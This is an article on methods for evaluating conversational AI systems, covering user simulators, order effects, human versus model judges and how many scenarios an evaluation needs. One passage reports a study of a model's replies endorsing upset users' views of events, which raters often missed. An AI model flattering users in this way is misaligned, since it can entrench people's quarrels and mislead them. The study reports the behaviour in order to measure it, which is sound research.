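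Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the personas. Juneja and Lomidze chose it from seven models partly because it didn't break character to refuse. Each persona first talked to Replika about ordinary topics like family and hobbies, since companion apps often treat new accounts differently. After that, the personas worked through scenarios about topics such as self-harm and substance use.

The checking model, called PACE, handled every message as follows:

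1. The simulator drafts a message.
2. PACE scores the draft from 0 to 1, considering whether it sounds like the persona, fits the scenario and follows from the last few turns. It also writes three to six short suggestions.
3. If the score is at least 0.8, the software sends the message to Replika.
4. If the score is lower, the simulator rewrites the message using the suggestions. It can do this twice.
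5. If no version reaches 0.8, the software sends the one with the highest score.

PACE agreed well with human judgements of the same messages, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) above 0.90. A checker like this can catch a depressed persona who starts to sound like a therapist. But it compares each message with the persona's description, so it can't correct a wrong description.

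Juneja and Lomidze also had the simulator fill in standard psychological questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range. This rules out a gross failure but little else, because a model told to play a severely depressed person can infer which answers such a person would give. Conversation is harder to get right. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counsellors and students who practised on simulated patients found that the patients mostly seemed motivated and ready for change, and wanted more resistance from them.

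Small changes to the simulator can greatly change the results. Negi and colleagues compared an ordinary simulated driver with one who used deliberate strategies, such as piling up constraints or switching topic and coming back. The car's assistant failed in 19.2% of conversations with the ordinary driver and 82.7% with the strategic one. Some of the increase may have come from the strategic drivers' different personas and sometimes longer conversation limit. The strategies are useful for finding faults, but neither percentage is an estimate of how often the assistant would fail real drivers.

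### What simulators get wrong

The most detailed study is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. They used $\tau$-bench, a customer-service test with 165 tasks such as returning a product or changing a flight. People and 31 simulators played the same customers and talked to the same system.

The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. In one conversation the system pulled up the wrong booking, and the human customer said so twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and suggested something else the system could do.

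The simulated users were also too articulate. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In maths tutoring, Dou and colleagues found that people averaged 15.5 words per message, while a simulator without a detailed profile averaged 89.5.

The prompted models in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* also disclosed too much too soon, revealing 70–77% of their goal in the first message, well above the 56% given earlier for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe a customer returning an air purifier who typed a name and postcode and waited to be asked for more. That person needed eight messages, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, needed three.

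All of this makes the system's work easier and changes the kinds of failure evaluators see. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. An evaluator who relied on simulated conversations would learn less about what happens when customers misunderstand or forget something.

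Telling the simulator to behave more like a person can make it less like one overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The simulator's overall similarity to people, on an index from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

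A model trained on real users' messages imitates their style better than a general-purpose model does. For *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated conversation and had to pick out the human. They succeeded more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time when the model was a small one trained to do so, which is no better than guessing.

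Models trained this way tend to stray from the scenario instead. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* introduces UserLM-2.0, which its developers trained both to cover the user's goal and to evade a detector of simulated text. They counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, avoided basic errors and passed at least one of three tests of naturalness. By this measure, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 6.7% of the best prompted model's and 80.2% of real conversations.

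Its success rate fell from 91% when the goal had one part to 13% when it had seven. A detailed scenario could easily have a seven-part goal, so an evaluator would have to discard most of the conversations, which always risks introducing bias.

Evaluators also can't rely on a language model alone to judge whether a simulator is realistic. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automatic judge rated simulated users higher for quality than a human reference set, with averages of 0.851 and 0.772. The judge's criteria favored sustained, coherent follow-up, and the simulators were more verbose and cooperative than the people.

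### Whether the errors change a comparison

An unrealistic simulator can still give the right answer about which system is better. Let $b_A$ be system A's score with the simulator minus its score with people, and define $b_B$ in the same way. Then

$$D_{\text{sim}} = D_{\text{people}} + (b_A - b_B),$$

where $D$ is A's score minus B's. If the simulator makes both systems look ten points better, the error cancels.

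The simulator's bias won't cancel if the systems differ in how well they handle difficult users. In the tenant example, system A asks for the landlord's reason and system B doesn't. A simulator that volunteers the reason in its first message gives it to B without B having to ask. So $b_B$ is larger than $b_A$, and A's main advantage disappears.

Much of the evidence on simulators concerns $b$ for a single system. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested a system that succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. Seshadri and colleagues found that the choice of simulator also affected the success rate. On 115 retail tasks, the assistant they tested succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

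The error also varied between tasks. Seshadri and colleagues sorted their 18 tasks into six levels by how often the assistant had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Selection probably explains some of the rise from zero to 30.8%, because the assistant would tend to do better in any new set of runs on tasks chosen for five failures in a row. Selection explains the drop from 60% to 39.0% less well.

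Neither study shows whether the errors would cancel out when two systems are compared. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their simulated conversations with another system, but not the human ones.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. Participants worked through medical scenarios, naming the conditions that might be responsible and deciding how urgently to seek care. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group that chose its own sources.

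Simulated patients did much better than the people, identifying relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated interactions didn't predict the failures they had seen with people. This isn't surprising, since a person can forget to mention a symptom or overlook the right suggestion in a long reply, while a simulator has the whole scenario in its prompt and processes every word. The human participants were also acting, so the study compares simulators with people playing patients, not with actual patients.

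SimulatorArena is more encouraging and tests the comparison of systems most directly. Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for the workers in their 909 conversations, and a language model rated how well each assistant did. They grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups for each task, then compared each group's average rating with the one from the human conversations.

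| | Maths tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulator with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Model's ratings of the human conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The figures are rank correlations with people's own ratings. The profile described the user in detail, including typical message length, how often they asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. The last row is for the judging model's ratings of the real conversations, so it shows roughly how much agreement was lost without a simulator. Using a simulator with a profile reduced agreement only a little further for tutoring, but considerably further for documents.

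Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the same conversation that the simulator later replayed, which may have inflated the agreement. If a worker complained because an assistant was bad, the profile would describe someone who complains, and the simulator might then complain to the same assistant. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists this leak among ten faults that simulators can have.

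Workers who wrote documents gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two weak Phi-3 models. Much of the correlation may therefore come from spotting those two. When Dou and colleagues used their best document simulator to compare 18 assistants, 17 received interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and the other, a Phi-3 model, received 5.57. SimulatorArena is therefore good evidence that simulators can identify a clearly inferior system, but much weaker evidence that they can choose between two good ones.

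The simulator that behaves most like real users may not be the best at ranking systems. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps with an AI agent. One they had designed behaved most like the users, but SimulatorArena's simulator came closest to reproducing the users' ranking of the agents. Evaluators comparing systems therefore have to check how well a simulator's rankings match those of real users.

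### When a simulator will do

A simulator is a reasonable choice when the transcript contains everything the evaluator needs, such as whether the assistant asked for the reference number before promising a refund. It also suits finding faults during development and testing situations that would put people at risk. People are needed to assess whether users understood, learned something or felt better. They are also the safer choice when two systems perform similarly, or when the intended users differ from anyone the simulator has been checked against.

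For uses in between, the evaluator can calibrate the simulator on a human sample. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and using separate human conversations to improve the simulator and to test it. If the broadband company had 400 scenarios, it could select a total of 60 by sampling at random within each type of problem, and have real customers play them with both assistants. It could then use 20 to adjust the simulator and the other 40 to test it.

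With the first 20, the company compares how long the messages are, how many facts the first one contains, how often customers object, and when they leave. A language model can help compare individual conversations if people check the close calls. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a model and human labellers judged which of two simulations was more faithful to the original user. They agreed 80.5% of the time when the model's scores were one point apart, and 97.4% when the gap was at least three points.

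The company should then add faults to the simulator on purpose to see whether its checks detect them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did this with their ten faults, which included changing the user's goal, stopping early and approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks detected only five or six of them. None detected a simulated user that favoured one system, the most damaging fault for a comparison. Their combined scores were even higher for simulators that approved broken work. The team's own checks detected all ten faults, but the team had designed both the checks and the faults.

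The remaining 40 scenarios show how far the simulator distorts the comparison. Suppose the company counts how often each assistant resolves the dispute correctly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, 40 scenarios | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Simulator, same 40 scenarios | 75% | 72.5% | 2.5 points |
| Simulator, all 400 scenarios | 76% | 72% | 4 points |

The simulator flatters both assistants, but it flatters B more, and so understates A's lead by 7.5 points. Adding this to the result for the full bank gives an estimated lead of 11.5 points:

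$$\hat{D} = D_{\text{sim, all}} + (D_{\text{people, sample}} - D_{\text{sim, sample}}).$$

The correction is uncertain because it comes from only 40 scenarios. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, across scenarios, between A's lead with customers and A's lead with the simulator. If the two leads vary equally and the bank is large, the variance of $\hat{D}$ is about $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the human result alone. With $\rho = 0.8$, the 40 human scenarios give about the same precision as 100 would without the simulator. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the correction adds more noise than it removes, and the company should use the human result alone.

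Running the same scenarios with a second simulator, built on a different model, shows how much the result depends on the first simulator. But both simulators can be too polite, so their agreement can't replace the human sample. The company also needs new human conversations when it tests a new assistant or adds a new group of customers, because it doesn't yet know how much the simulator overstates performance in those cases. Seshadri and colleagues found an average gap between simulated and human success rates of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a simulator calibrated on one group could give seriously misleading results for another.

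## Running and judging matched conversations

Running or judging the conversations badly can spoil a comparison even when the scenario and player are good. The procedure in *LearnLM* is a sound model, and applying it to the broadband dispute takes seven steps.

1. Brief the player. A short quiz catches misunderstandings that might otherwise affect only one of the two conversations.
2. Hide the systems' names. Both assistants appear in the same chat window, as "first" and "second", so a player who likes one company's products can't knowingly favour them.
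3. Randomise which system comes first. The software picks the order separately for each pair. If A always came first, B would always get a player who had practised on A.
4. Start both conversations identically. The opening message, bills and company policy are the same for both assistants, so neither has an easier start.
5. Set a minimum length. LearnLM's minimum of five messages from each side stopped players from judging a tutor on one reply. The four systems averaged between 9.7 and 11.0 replies, so most players probably went well beyond the minimum.
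6. Question the player after each conversation, and again after both. Asking about the first conversation before the second begins records an impression that the second can't alter.
7. Pass both transcripts to separate judges. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* explains that playing a student well can conflict with assessing the tutor, so the team gave the two jobs to different people.

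The judges shouldn't see the systems' names or the player's ratings either, and the software should choose afresh which transcript each judge reads first.

### What players can still recognise

People can sometimes recognize a system even when its name is hidden. The arena's players used an interface built for blind comparison and weren't told which models were taking part. The interface also hid the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The team limited how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason so that slow replies wouldn't disrupt the conversation, and this also made the model harder to identify.

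A system's style is harder to hide. In the December 2024 study, LearnLM's replies averaged 174 words and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 130. Every pair included LearnLM, and players averaged six or seven pairs each, so an attentive player could have learnt to recognise the recurring tutor.

The arena probably had the same weakness. It had a reported average of 6.8 players for each pair of models in each scenario. Its 1,333 match-ups were spread over 49 scenarios, which works out to about four pairs per scenario. Five models can form ten pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had exactly four rivals, so it seems to have been in every pair. Adding some pairs without the main system would make that system less conspicuous and test its rivals directly against each other.

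Evaluators can remove some clues to which system is which before judges read the transcripts. In their comparison of a chatbot with a person, Doğruöz and Skantze corrected spelling and capitalisation so that formatting wouldn't reveal which was which, although the chatbot's replies were still somewhat longer. When comparing two AI systems, it is better to leave the text alone, because real users see the formatting and length. Evaluators can instead ask players and judges at the end which system they think they saw. If many guess correctly, evaluators can check whether those people's ratings differ from everyone else's.

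### What the first conversation teaches the player

If the first assistant explains that a cancelled TV package runs until the end of the following month, the player knows that April's charge was correct and may accept the second assistant's offer of £36 without asking why. The second assistant then has an easier customer, regardless of its own quality. Whatever the first assistant said, the player may also be more practised or more tired by the second conversation, which can affect the result.

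Randomising the order deals with general effects like practice, but not necessarily with what a player learns. Let $\delta$ be A's true lead over B, and let $p$ be the general gain from going second. Let $\lambda_A$ be the extra gain from following A, and $\lambda_B$ the extra gain from following B. The expected difference between A's rating and B's is then

$$D_{A\text{ first}} = \delta - p - \lambda_A, \qquad D_{B\text{ first}} = \delta + p + \lambda_B.$$

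With equal numbers of pairs in each order, the average is $\delta + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)/2$. The general effect $p$ cancels, but the learning effects cancel only if they are equal. If B explains the notice period and A doesn't, players who start with B will be easier for A to satisfy, so B's explanation will raise A's score.

The following average ratings are invented, on a seven-point scale.

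| Order | A's rating | B's rating | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| B first | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

A leads B by 0.5 points on average. But in players' first conversations, A scores 5.1 and B scores 4.9, a lead of only 0.2. The other 0.3 points come from what players learned from B before they used A.

The evaluator first compares A's lead in the two orders to detect an order effect. The leads differ by 0.6, so order matters, but a practice effect, meaning a general gain from going second, could produce the same gap without biasing the average. The evaluator then adds the two ratings in each pair. The totals are 10.0 when A goes first and 10.6 when B does. A practice effect would raise both totals equally, so the difference of 0.6 estimates $\lambda_B - \lambda_A$. Half of this difference, 0.3, is the bias in A's average lead.

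This second check needs a lot of data because the totals come from different players, some more generous than others. Using only first conversations avoids the bias but loses the benefits of matching, so with the illustrative variances used earlier, it would take about four times as many pairs to reach the same precision. Using a different player for each system would also prevent carry-over and would need only about 40% more pairs, because both conversations would still share a topic.

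For more direct evidence, the evaluator can count how often the customer in the transcripts mentions the notice period before the assistant does. If this happens only in second conversations, players are using what they learnt in the first. The evaluator can also have a few players talk to the same assistant twice, under the labels "first" and "second", so that any consistent preference must come from the order. *LearnLM* randomised the order but doesn't report results for each order separately, so readers can't tell how much the order mattered.

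Telling players to forget the first conversation probably isn't enough. Doğruöz and Skantze asked the person who took the chatbot's place to "erase" their memory between chats, which nobody can do reliably. A user simulator can start each conversation from the same prompt, with no record of the last one. For human players, the conversation plan can list what the customer doesn't know at the start, and judges can flag any player who seems to know it.

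### Rating one conversation or comparing two

Judges can score each conversation separately or choose the better of two. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) introduced an early method for comparing whole conversations. Paid online workers saw two conversations side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and the human messages in grey. They then answered one question comparing the chatbots, such as which they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation.

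Li, Weston and Roller first tested 13 wordings of their questions on pairs of conversations where one speaker was clearly better. When they asked workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to pick the more interesting one, 86.7% agreed. When they asked which speaker was more boring to talk to, only 69.6% agreed. Each wording had only about 20 answers, so some of this gap could be chance. Still, the test is inexpensive and can expose a confusing question.

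Each worker first compared a weak chatbot with a person, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who preferred the chatbot. They also ran comparisons with the same chatbot on both sides. The votes split close to 50–50, so workers had no strong bias towards the left or the right.

Their comparisons weren't matched pairs. The researchers reused conversations from earlier projects, so the two chatbots could have talked to different people about different things. Reusing conversations let them compare new chatbots with old ones cheaply, but it brought back the differences in users and topics that scenarios are meant to reduce. Facebook's developers made the method their main evaluation in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020).

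Comparing conversations side by side has two advantages. A judge who tends to be generous will be generous to both systems, so the habit doesn't favor either one. Judges can also express a preference too small to show up on a scale, for instance when both tutors deserve a six out of seven but one is slightly better. In one set of chatbots, *ACUTE-EVAL* found significant differences between eight pairs with side-by-side comparisons and six pairs with numerical ratings.

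The advantage isn't guaranteed. In a second set, numerical ratings showed significant differences in how engaging the chatbots were for five of nine pairs, while side-by-side comparison of conversations with people showed them for three. The earlier study by Smith and colleagues also found that no method was best for every pair of chatbots.

Evaluators also can't tell from a comparison whether either system is good enough to use. If both assistants promise the full £54, judges may prefer the politer one, although both have broken company policy. Separate ratings let evaluators see that both broke the policy and why judges preferred one assistant.

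*LearnLM* used both methods. Judges read one transcript, answered 31 questions about it, did the same for the other, and then answered five questions comparing the two. This order is probably better than showing long transcripts side by side. LearnLM's replies alone averaged about 1,900 words per conversation, so a judge who read both conversations before answering any questions would have a lot to remember.

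Judges could also mark a statement as not applicable and give a reason, such as that the tutor had no opportunity to do what the statement described. This option is worth copying because it separates a failure by the system from a scenario that never tested the quality. If most judges say that an assistant had no chance to handle a frustrated customer, the evaluator should change the scenario.

### Two tests of AI tutors

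The December 2024 study compared LearnLM with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro using 2,360 conversations. The report's overview lists 186 players and 248 judges, but its detailed account lists 168 and 228.

About three judges read each pair of conversations, and the report lists 10,192 assessments in total. That total seems to include three questionnaires each time a judge read a pair, one for each conversation and one for the comparison, which would mean about 3,400 comparisons between systems.

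On average, the judges preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. These percentages measure the strength of the preference on a seven-point scale, not the margin in a vote. If 100% means that every judge chose "much better", then "slightly better" is 33%, so the average rating of LearnLM against GPT-4o was close to "slightly better". LearnLM's leads over the other two systems were about a third of that size.

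For the arena in May 2025, 189 players produced 1,333 match-ups, and 206 judges made 4,306 assessments of them. The judges rated each tutor on 25 points before comparing the two. They preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its rivals in 73.2% of match-ups, not counting ties. The report doesn't give the number of ties. If 30% of the match-ups were ties, for example, Gemini would have won about half of them all.

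Newer models have replaced all the systems in both studies, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The disagreement between players and judges matters more, because it could affect any evaluation that uses this design.

### Where players and judges disagreed

After playing students in the arena, players chose the conversation in which they had been better able to achieve their learning goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first on this question. The judges then read the same conversations and chose the tutor that had better helped the student achieve that goal. They clearly preferred Gemini.

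The players and the judges were all educators or experts on teaching, so a difference in expertise probably isn't the reason. The LearnLM team suggests that students and teachers value different things, because what a student finds helpful at the time may not be good teaching. One player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that, as a tutor, they thought it was no good.

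The questionnaires may have widened the gap. Judges worked through 25 points about teaching, such as whether the tutor encouraged active learning, right before comparing the two tutors, so they may have treated "helped the student achieve their goal" as another question about good teaching. The team could test this by having half the judges answer the comparison question first. If the gap shrank for those judges, question order would be part of the explanation.

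The split between players and judges was less complete in December 2024. It appeared when LearnLM was compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but both groups agreed that LearnLM was better than GPT-4o.

The team also ran a smaller study of medical education, with 50 new scenarios. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physicians who teach medicine judged the conversations. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM, while the students had no decisive preference.

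The evidence for the same split here is weak, although the results resemble it. The students' average answers favoured LearnLM on all four of their questions. Their 9.9% preference for it on enjoyment was larger than the physicians' 6.1% preference on better teaching. The physicians' result may have been clearer only because they gave about three ratings for each pair, while the student gave one. The study is better evidence that the procedure works in another field than that students and teachers disagree.

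Earlier research found much larger disagreements. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) had an expert rate conversations that users of Amazon's Alexa had already rated. The expert rated 56% of them low, while the users rated 40% low. Even when ratings were reduced to low and high, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.22.

Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, studied 1,920 conversations in which participants had acted out emotional situations with four chatbots. Three outside readers rated each conversation. For individual conversations, the readers' ratings correlated with the participants' own ratings at just 0.32. The readers also barely agreed with each other, so much of this mismatch was probably noise rather than a real difference in perspective.

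The readers' and players' average ratings for each chatbot matched much better, with a correlation of 0.97. But one chatbot stood out from the rest, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The correlation between their rankings of the chatbots was 0.61 and not statistically significant. The readers' ratings distinguished only the standout chatbot from the others, while the players' ratings showed finer differences.

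Comments in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) help explain why the two groups differ. People who had worked with a chatbot on a shared task tended to judge how well it cooperated, while outside readers paid more attention to features of the text, such as length, spelling and formality.

### Whose verdict should count

Players and judges can disagree and both be right if they are answering different questions. Averaging their ratings would hide this, so it is better to decide in advance what each group's ratings will be used to measure.

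| Question | Whose verdict to use |
|---|---|
| Was the explanation clear to a customer or student? | Players from the group that will use the system |
| Was the advice correct, and did it follow the deployer's instructions? | Judges who know the subject and have the relevant facts |
| Was the teaching or emotional support sound? | Judges with professional training |
| Will people choose to use the system again? | Real users, with players' ratings as a rough guide |
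| Did the student learn anything? | Neither, because this needs a test of what the student can do afterwards |

In the broadband dispute, a customer can say whether they understood why they were getting £36, but they would need to know the policy to judge whether the amount was right. A customer who received £54 by mistake would probably be delighted.

Users can also miss behaviour that may harm them. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected GPT-5.6's replies to people who were upset or wanted advice. They looked for replies that endorsed the person's view of events, which might make a quarrel harder to resolve. When two clinically trained raters agreed that a reply did this, ordinary raters noticed it only 60% of the time. The study covers only first replies, and the pattern could become more obvious or easier to accept over a whole conversation.

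But people can abandon a system even if judges approve of it. A student might leave a strict tutor for one that supplies the answers. In *LearnLM*, players who found a tutor warm and competent were more willing to use it again. A general good impression may explain part of this link, because players answered all these questions in the same sitting, but the link is still a reason to ask them about more than their learning goal.

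If the players are experts and not members of the target group, their main contribution is the conversation, and the judges' verdict should usually carry more weight.

If players and judges disagree about the overall winner, the evaluator should report both results and read some of the pairs they disagreed on. Players may have liked quick answers in tutoring, for example, or judges may have valued a thorough customer service explanation that customers found too long.

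### Language models as judges

A language model can read thousands of transcripts at little cost, and on some questions it now agrees with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), five experts assessed spoken role-play conversations. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer as the majority of experts in 89.3% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 77–88%. The model read text and the experts listened to audio, so they weren't always judging quite the same thing.

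Safety judgements can also be reliable when the criteria are narrow. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how chatbots respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. Clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and they agreed with model judges at least as closely. Agreement was this high partly because the developers had removed some questions and arranged the rest as a sequence of decisions.

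Broader questions are harder to judge automatically. The model judge in *ToolTurns* agreed with people at 0.68 on whether an assistant had completed its task, but only at 0.53 on the quality of the conversation. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports a much worse result on one measure. In one collection of student chats, the automated method classed 72% of conversations as related to an assignment, while human raters classed only 7% that way.

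The evidence on model judges is mixed for tutoring. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), four model judges agreed closely with the majority of three human raters on maths conversations, at 0.74–0.91. But Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at recognising when a tutor supported a student than when it challenged one, scoring 0.93 for support and 0.64 for challenge out of a possible 1. It missed almost half of the challenges teachers had identified. The teachers often disagreed too, and the passages were short. Still, an evaluator who relied on this judge could underrate a tutor whose main strength was making students think.

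Model judges also have biases. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including a preference for a model's own output, leniency, and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. A judge from a developer with no system in the comparison is therefore a sensible choice. The evaluator can also show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same.

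A model judge can agree with experts on most conversations and still compare two systems unfairly. Suppose experts find that assistants A and B each resolve 60 disputes out of 100. The model judge wrongly passes ten of A's failures and wrongly fails ten of B's successes. It agrees with the experts on 90% of the conversations, but counts 70 resolved disputes for A and 50 for B. Before using a model judge on the full set, the evaluator should have experts judge a sample of each system's conversations and compare the model judge's errors on A with its errors on B.

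## How many scenarios, players and judges are needed

To compare two fairly similar systems, an evaluator might need about 50 scenarios, seven or eight matched pairs on each, and several dozen players and judges. The total number of ratings matters less than how many different scenarios and people they come from.

### Ratings that share a source

The 10,192 assessments in *LearnLM* came from only 49 scenarios and a few hundred people. Many of them share the peculiarities of one scenario or one person, so they are weaker evidence than 10,192 independent assessments would be.

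Suppose 30 people play the broadband dispute with both assistants, and A does better 24 times. If A is unusually good at refunds, the next 30 players will probably favour it too. The 60 results would be strong evidence about this dispute, but weak evidence about whether A is better at helping customers with a broken router. Players and judges cause the same problem, because one who dislikes long replies will tend to prefer the briefer assistant every time.

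Averaging ratings reduces random error quickly only when the errors are independent, meaning that one rating's error doesn't help predict another's. When the errors tend to go in the same direction, an analysis that treats the ratings as independent will report too narrow a margin of error.

### The model that LearnLM used

The LearnLM team handled this with a hierarchical regression, a statistical model that allows for groups of related ratings. It treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the person who gave it, an adjustment for the scenario, and whatever is left over. The model estimates how much people and scenarios differ, and gives a wider margin of error when they differ a lot.

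For a judge's comparison of two systems, the model is

$$y = \mu + a_j + b_s + \varepsilon,$$

$$a_j \sim N(0, \sigma_a^2), \quad b_s \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2), \quad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $y$ is the rating on a scale from −3 to 3, with positive numbers favouring LearnLM. The evaluator wants to estimate $\mu$, the average preference. Judge $j$ tends to rate $a_j$ higher than the average judge, and scenario $s$ raises the rating by $b_s$ relative to the average scenario. Statisticians call $a_j$ and $b_s$ *random effects* because the model treats these judges and scenarios as samples from larger populations. The scenario effect is the difference between the two systems' interaction terms, so its variance is $2I$ in the earlier notation.

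The team fitted the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with starting assumptions. They made only a weak assumption that average ratings lay near the middle of the scale. The software drew 8,000 sets of plausible values for the model's unknowns. The estimate of $\mu$ was the average of its draws, and the interval was the narrowest range that contained 95% of them.

The judges of a pair all read the same conversations, so one tutor's lucky reply could sway all of them. The regression had no separate term for the pair, but this probably had little effect on the overall interval, because each pair belongs to one scenario and the scenario term accounts for most of the shared luck. Leaving out a term for the player could matter more, since players took part in several scenarios. The effect was probably small with 168 players, but it could have been larger in the team's medical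 study, which had only 18.

### Scenarios are a sample too

Psychologists long argued about whether test materials need a random effect. They routinely treated the people in an experiment as a sample, but analysed the words or pictures as if no others existed. Herbert H. Clark criticised this practice in a 1973 paper, *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) uses two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper to illustrate the problem. In the first, a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Researchers want to claim the second, but an analysis that ignores differences between words supports only the first. Likewise, "A is better on these 49 scenarios" is a narrower claim than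 "A is a better tutor".

The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that false positives could reach at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommended models with random effects for both people and materials, much like the regression in *LearnLM*.

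Adding participants doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with moderate differences between test items, Westfall and colleagues compared the usual analysis with one that allowed for those differences. The correct analysis reduced the apparent strength of the effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 items, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 items. The larger group of participants had made the effect look stronger in the usual analysis, although the result still depended on a few items.

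Schuurman (2011) summarises a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that Clark's remedy is often unnecessary because the usual analysis is enough if researchers carefully match or counterbalance their materials. Matched pairs do this well, but they don't remove the interaction between system and scenario.

### More scenarios or more conversations

With $S$ scenarios and $n$ matched pairs on each, the variance of the average difference between two systems is

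$$\frac{2I}{S} + \frac{2E}{Sn}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of scenarios, and only more scenarios can reduce it. The second comes from random variation in individual conversations and ratings, and falls as the total number of pairs rises. The table uses the earlier illustrative values, $I = 0.16$ and $E = 1.0$, and assumes for now that every pair has a new player and judge.

| Scenarios | Pairs on each | Total pairs | Standard error |
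|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | 340 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 17 | 340 | 0.15 |
| 49 | 7 | 343 | 0.11 |
| 85 | 4 | 340 | 0.10 |
| 340 | 1 | 340 | 0.08 |

Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.08 in every row, which is right only in the last row, where each pair has its own scenario. Two equally good systems would appear significantly different about 40% of the time with ten scenarios and about 15% of the time with 49, instead of 5%.

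For the same number of conversations, more scenarios give a more precise result. Having few scenarios also limits how much precision extra conversations can add. With ten scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 0.18 however many people play them. If A's true lead is 0.3 points, the chance of a statistically significant result can't exceed 39%, even with unlimited conversations. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) describe this limit in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* and note that researchers often overlook it. They cite a review of one research area where studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items.

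Rearranging the formula gives the number of scenarios an evaluation needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a lead at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than the lead divided by 2.8. The following numbers assume seven pairs on each scenario.

| True lead on a seven-point scale | Scenarios | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 19 | 133 |
| 0.3 points | 53 | 371 |
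| 0.2 points | 119 | 833 |
| 0.1 points | 475 | 3,325 |

An evaluator should replace $I$ and $E$ with estimates from a pilot. The pilot needs at least two pairs on each scenario. With only one, the evaluator can't tell whether A did well because the scenario suited it or because it was lucky.

The formula assumes that each scenario has the same number of pairs. If players choose their own scenarios and ten of the 49 account for half the pairs, the first term is as large as it would be with about 32 equally popular scenarios. This is another reason to assign scenarios to players.

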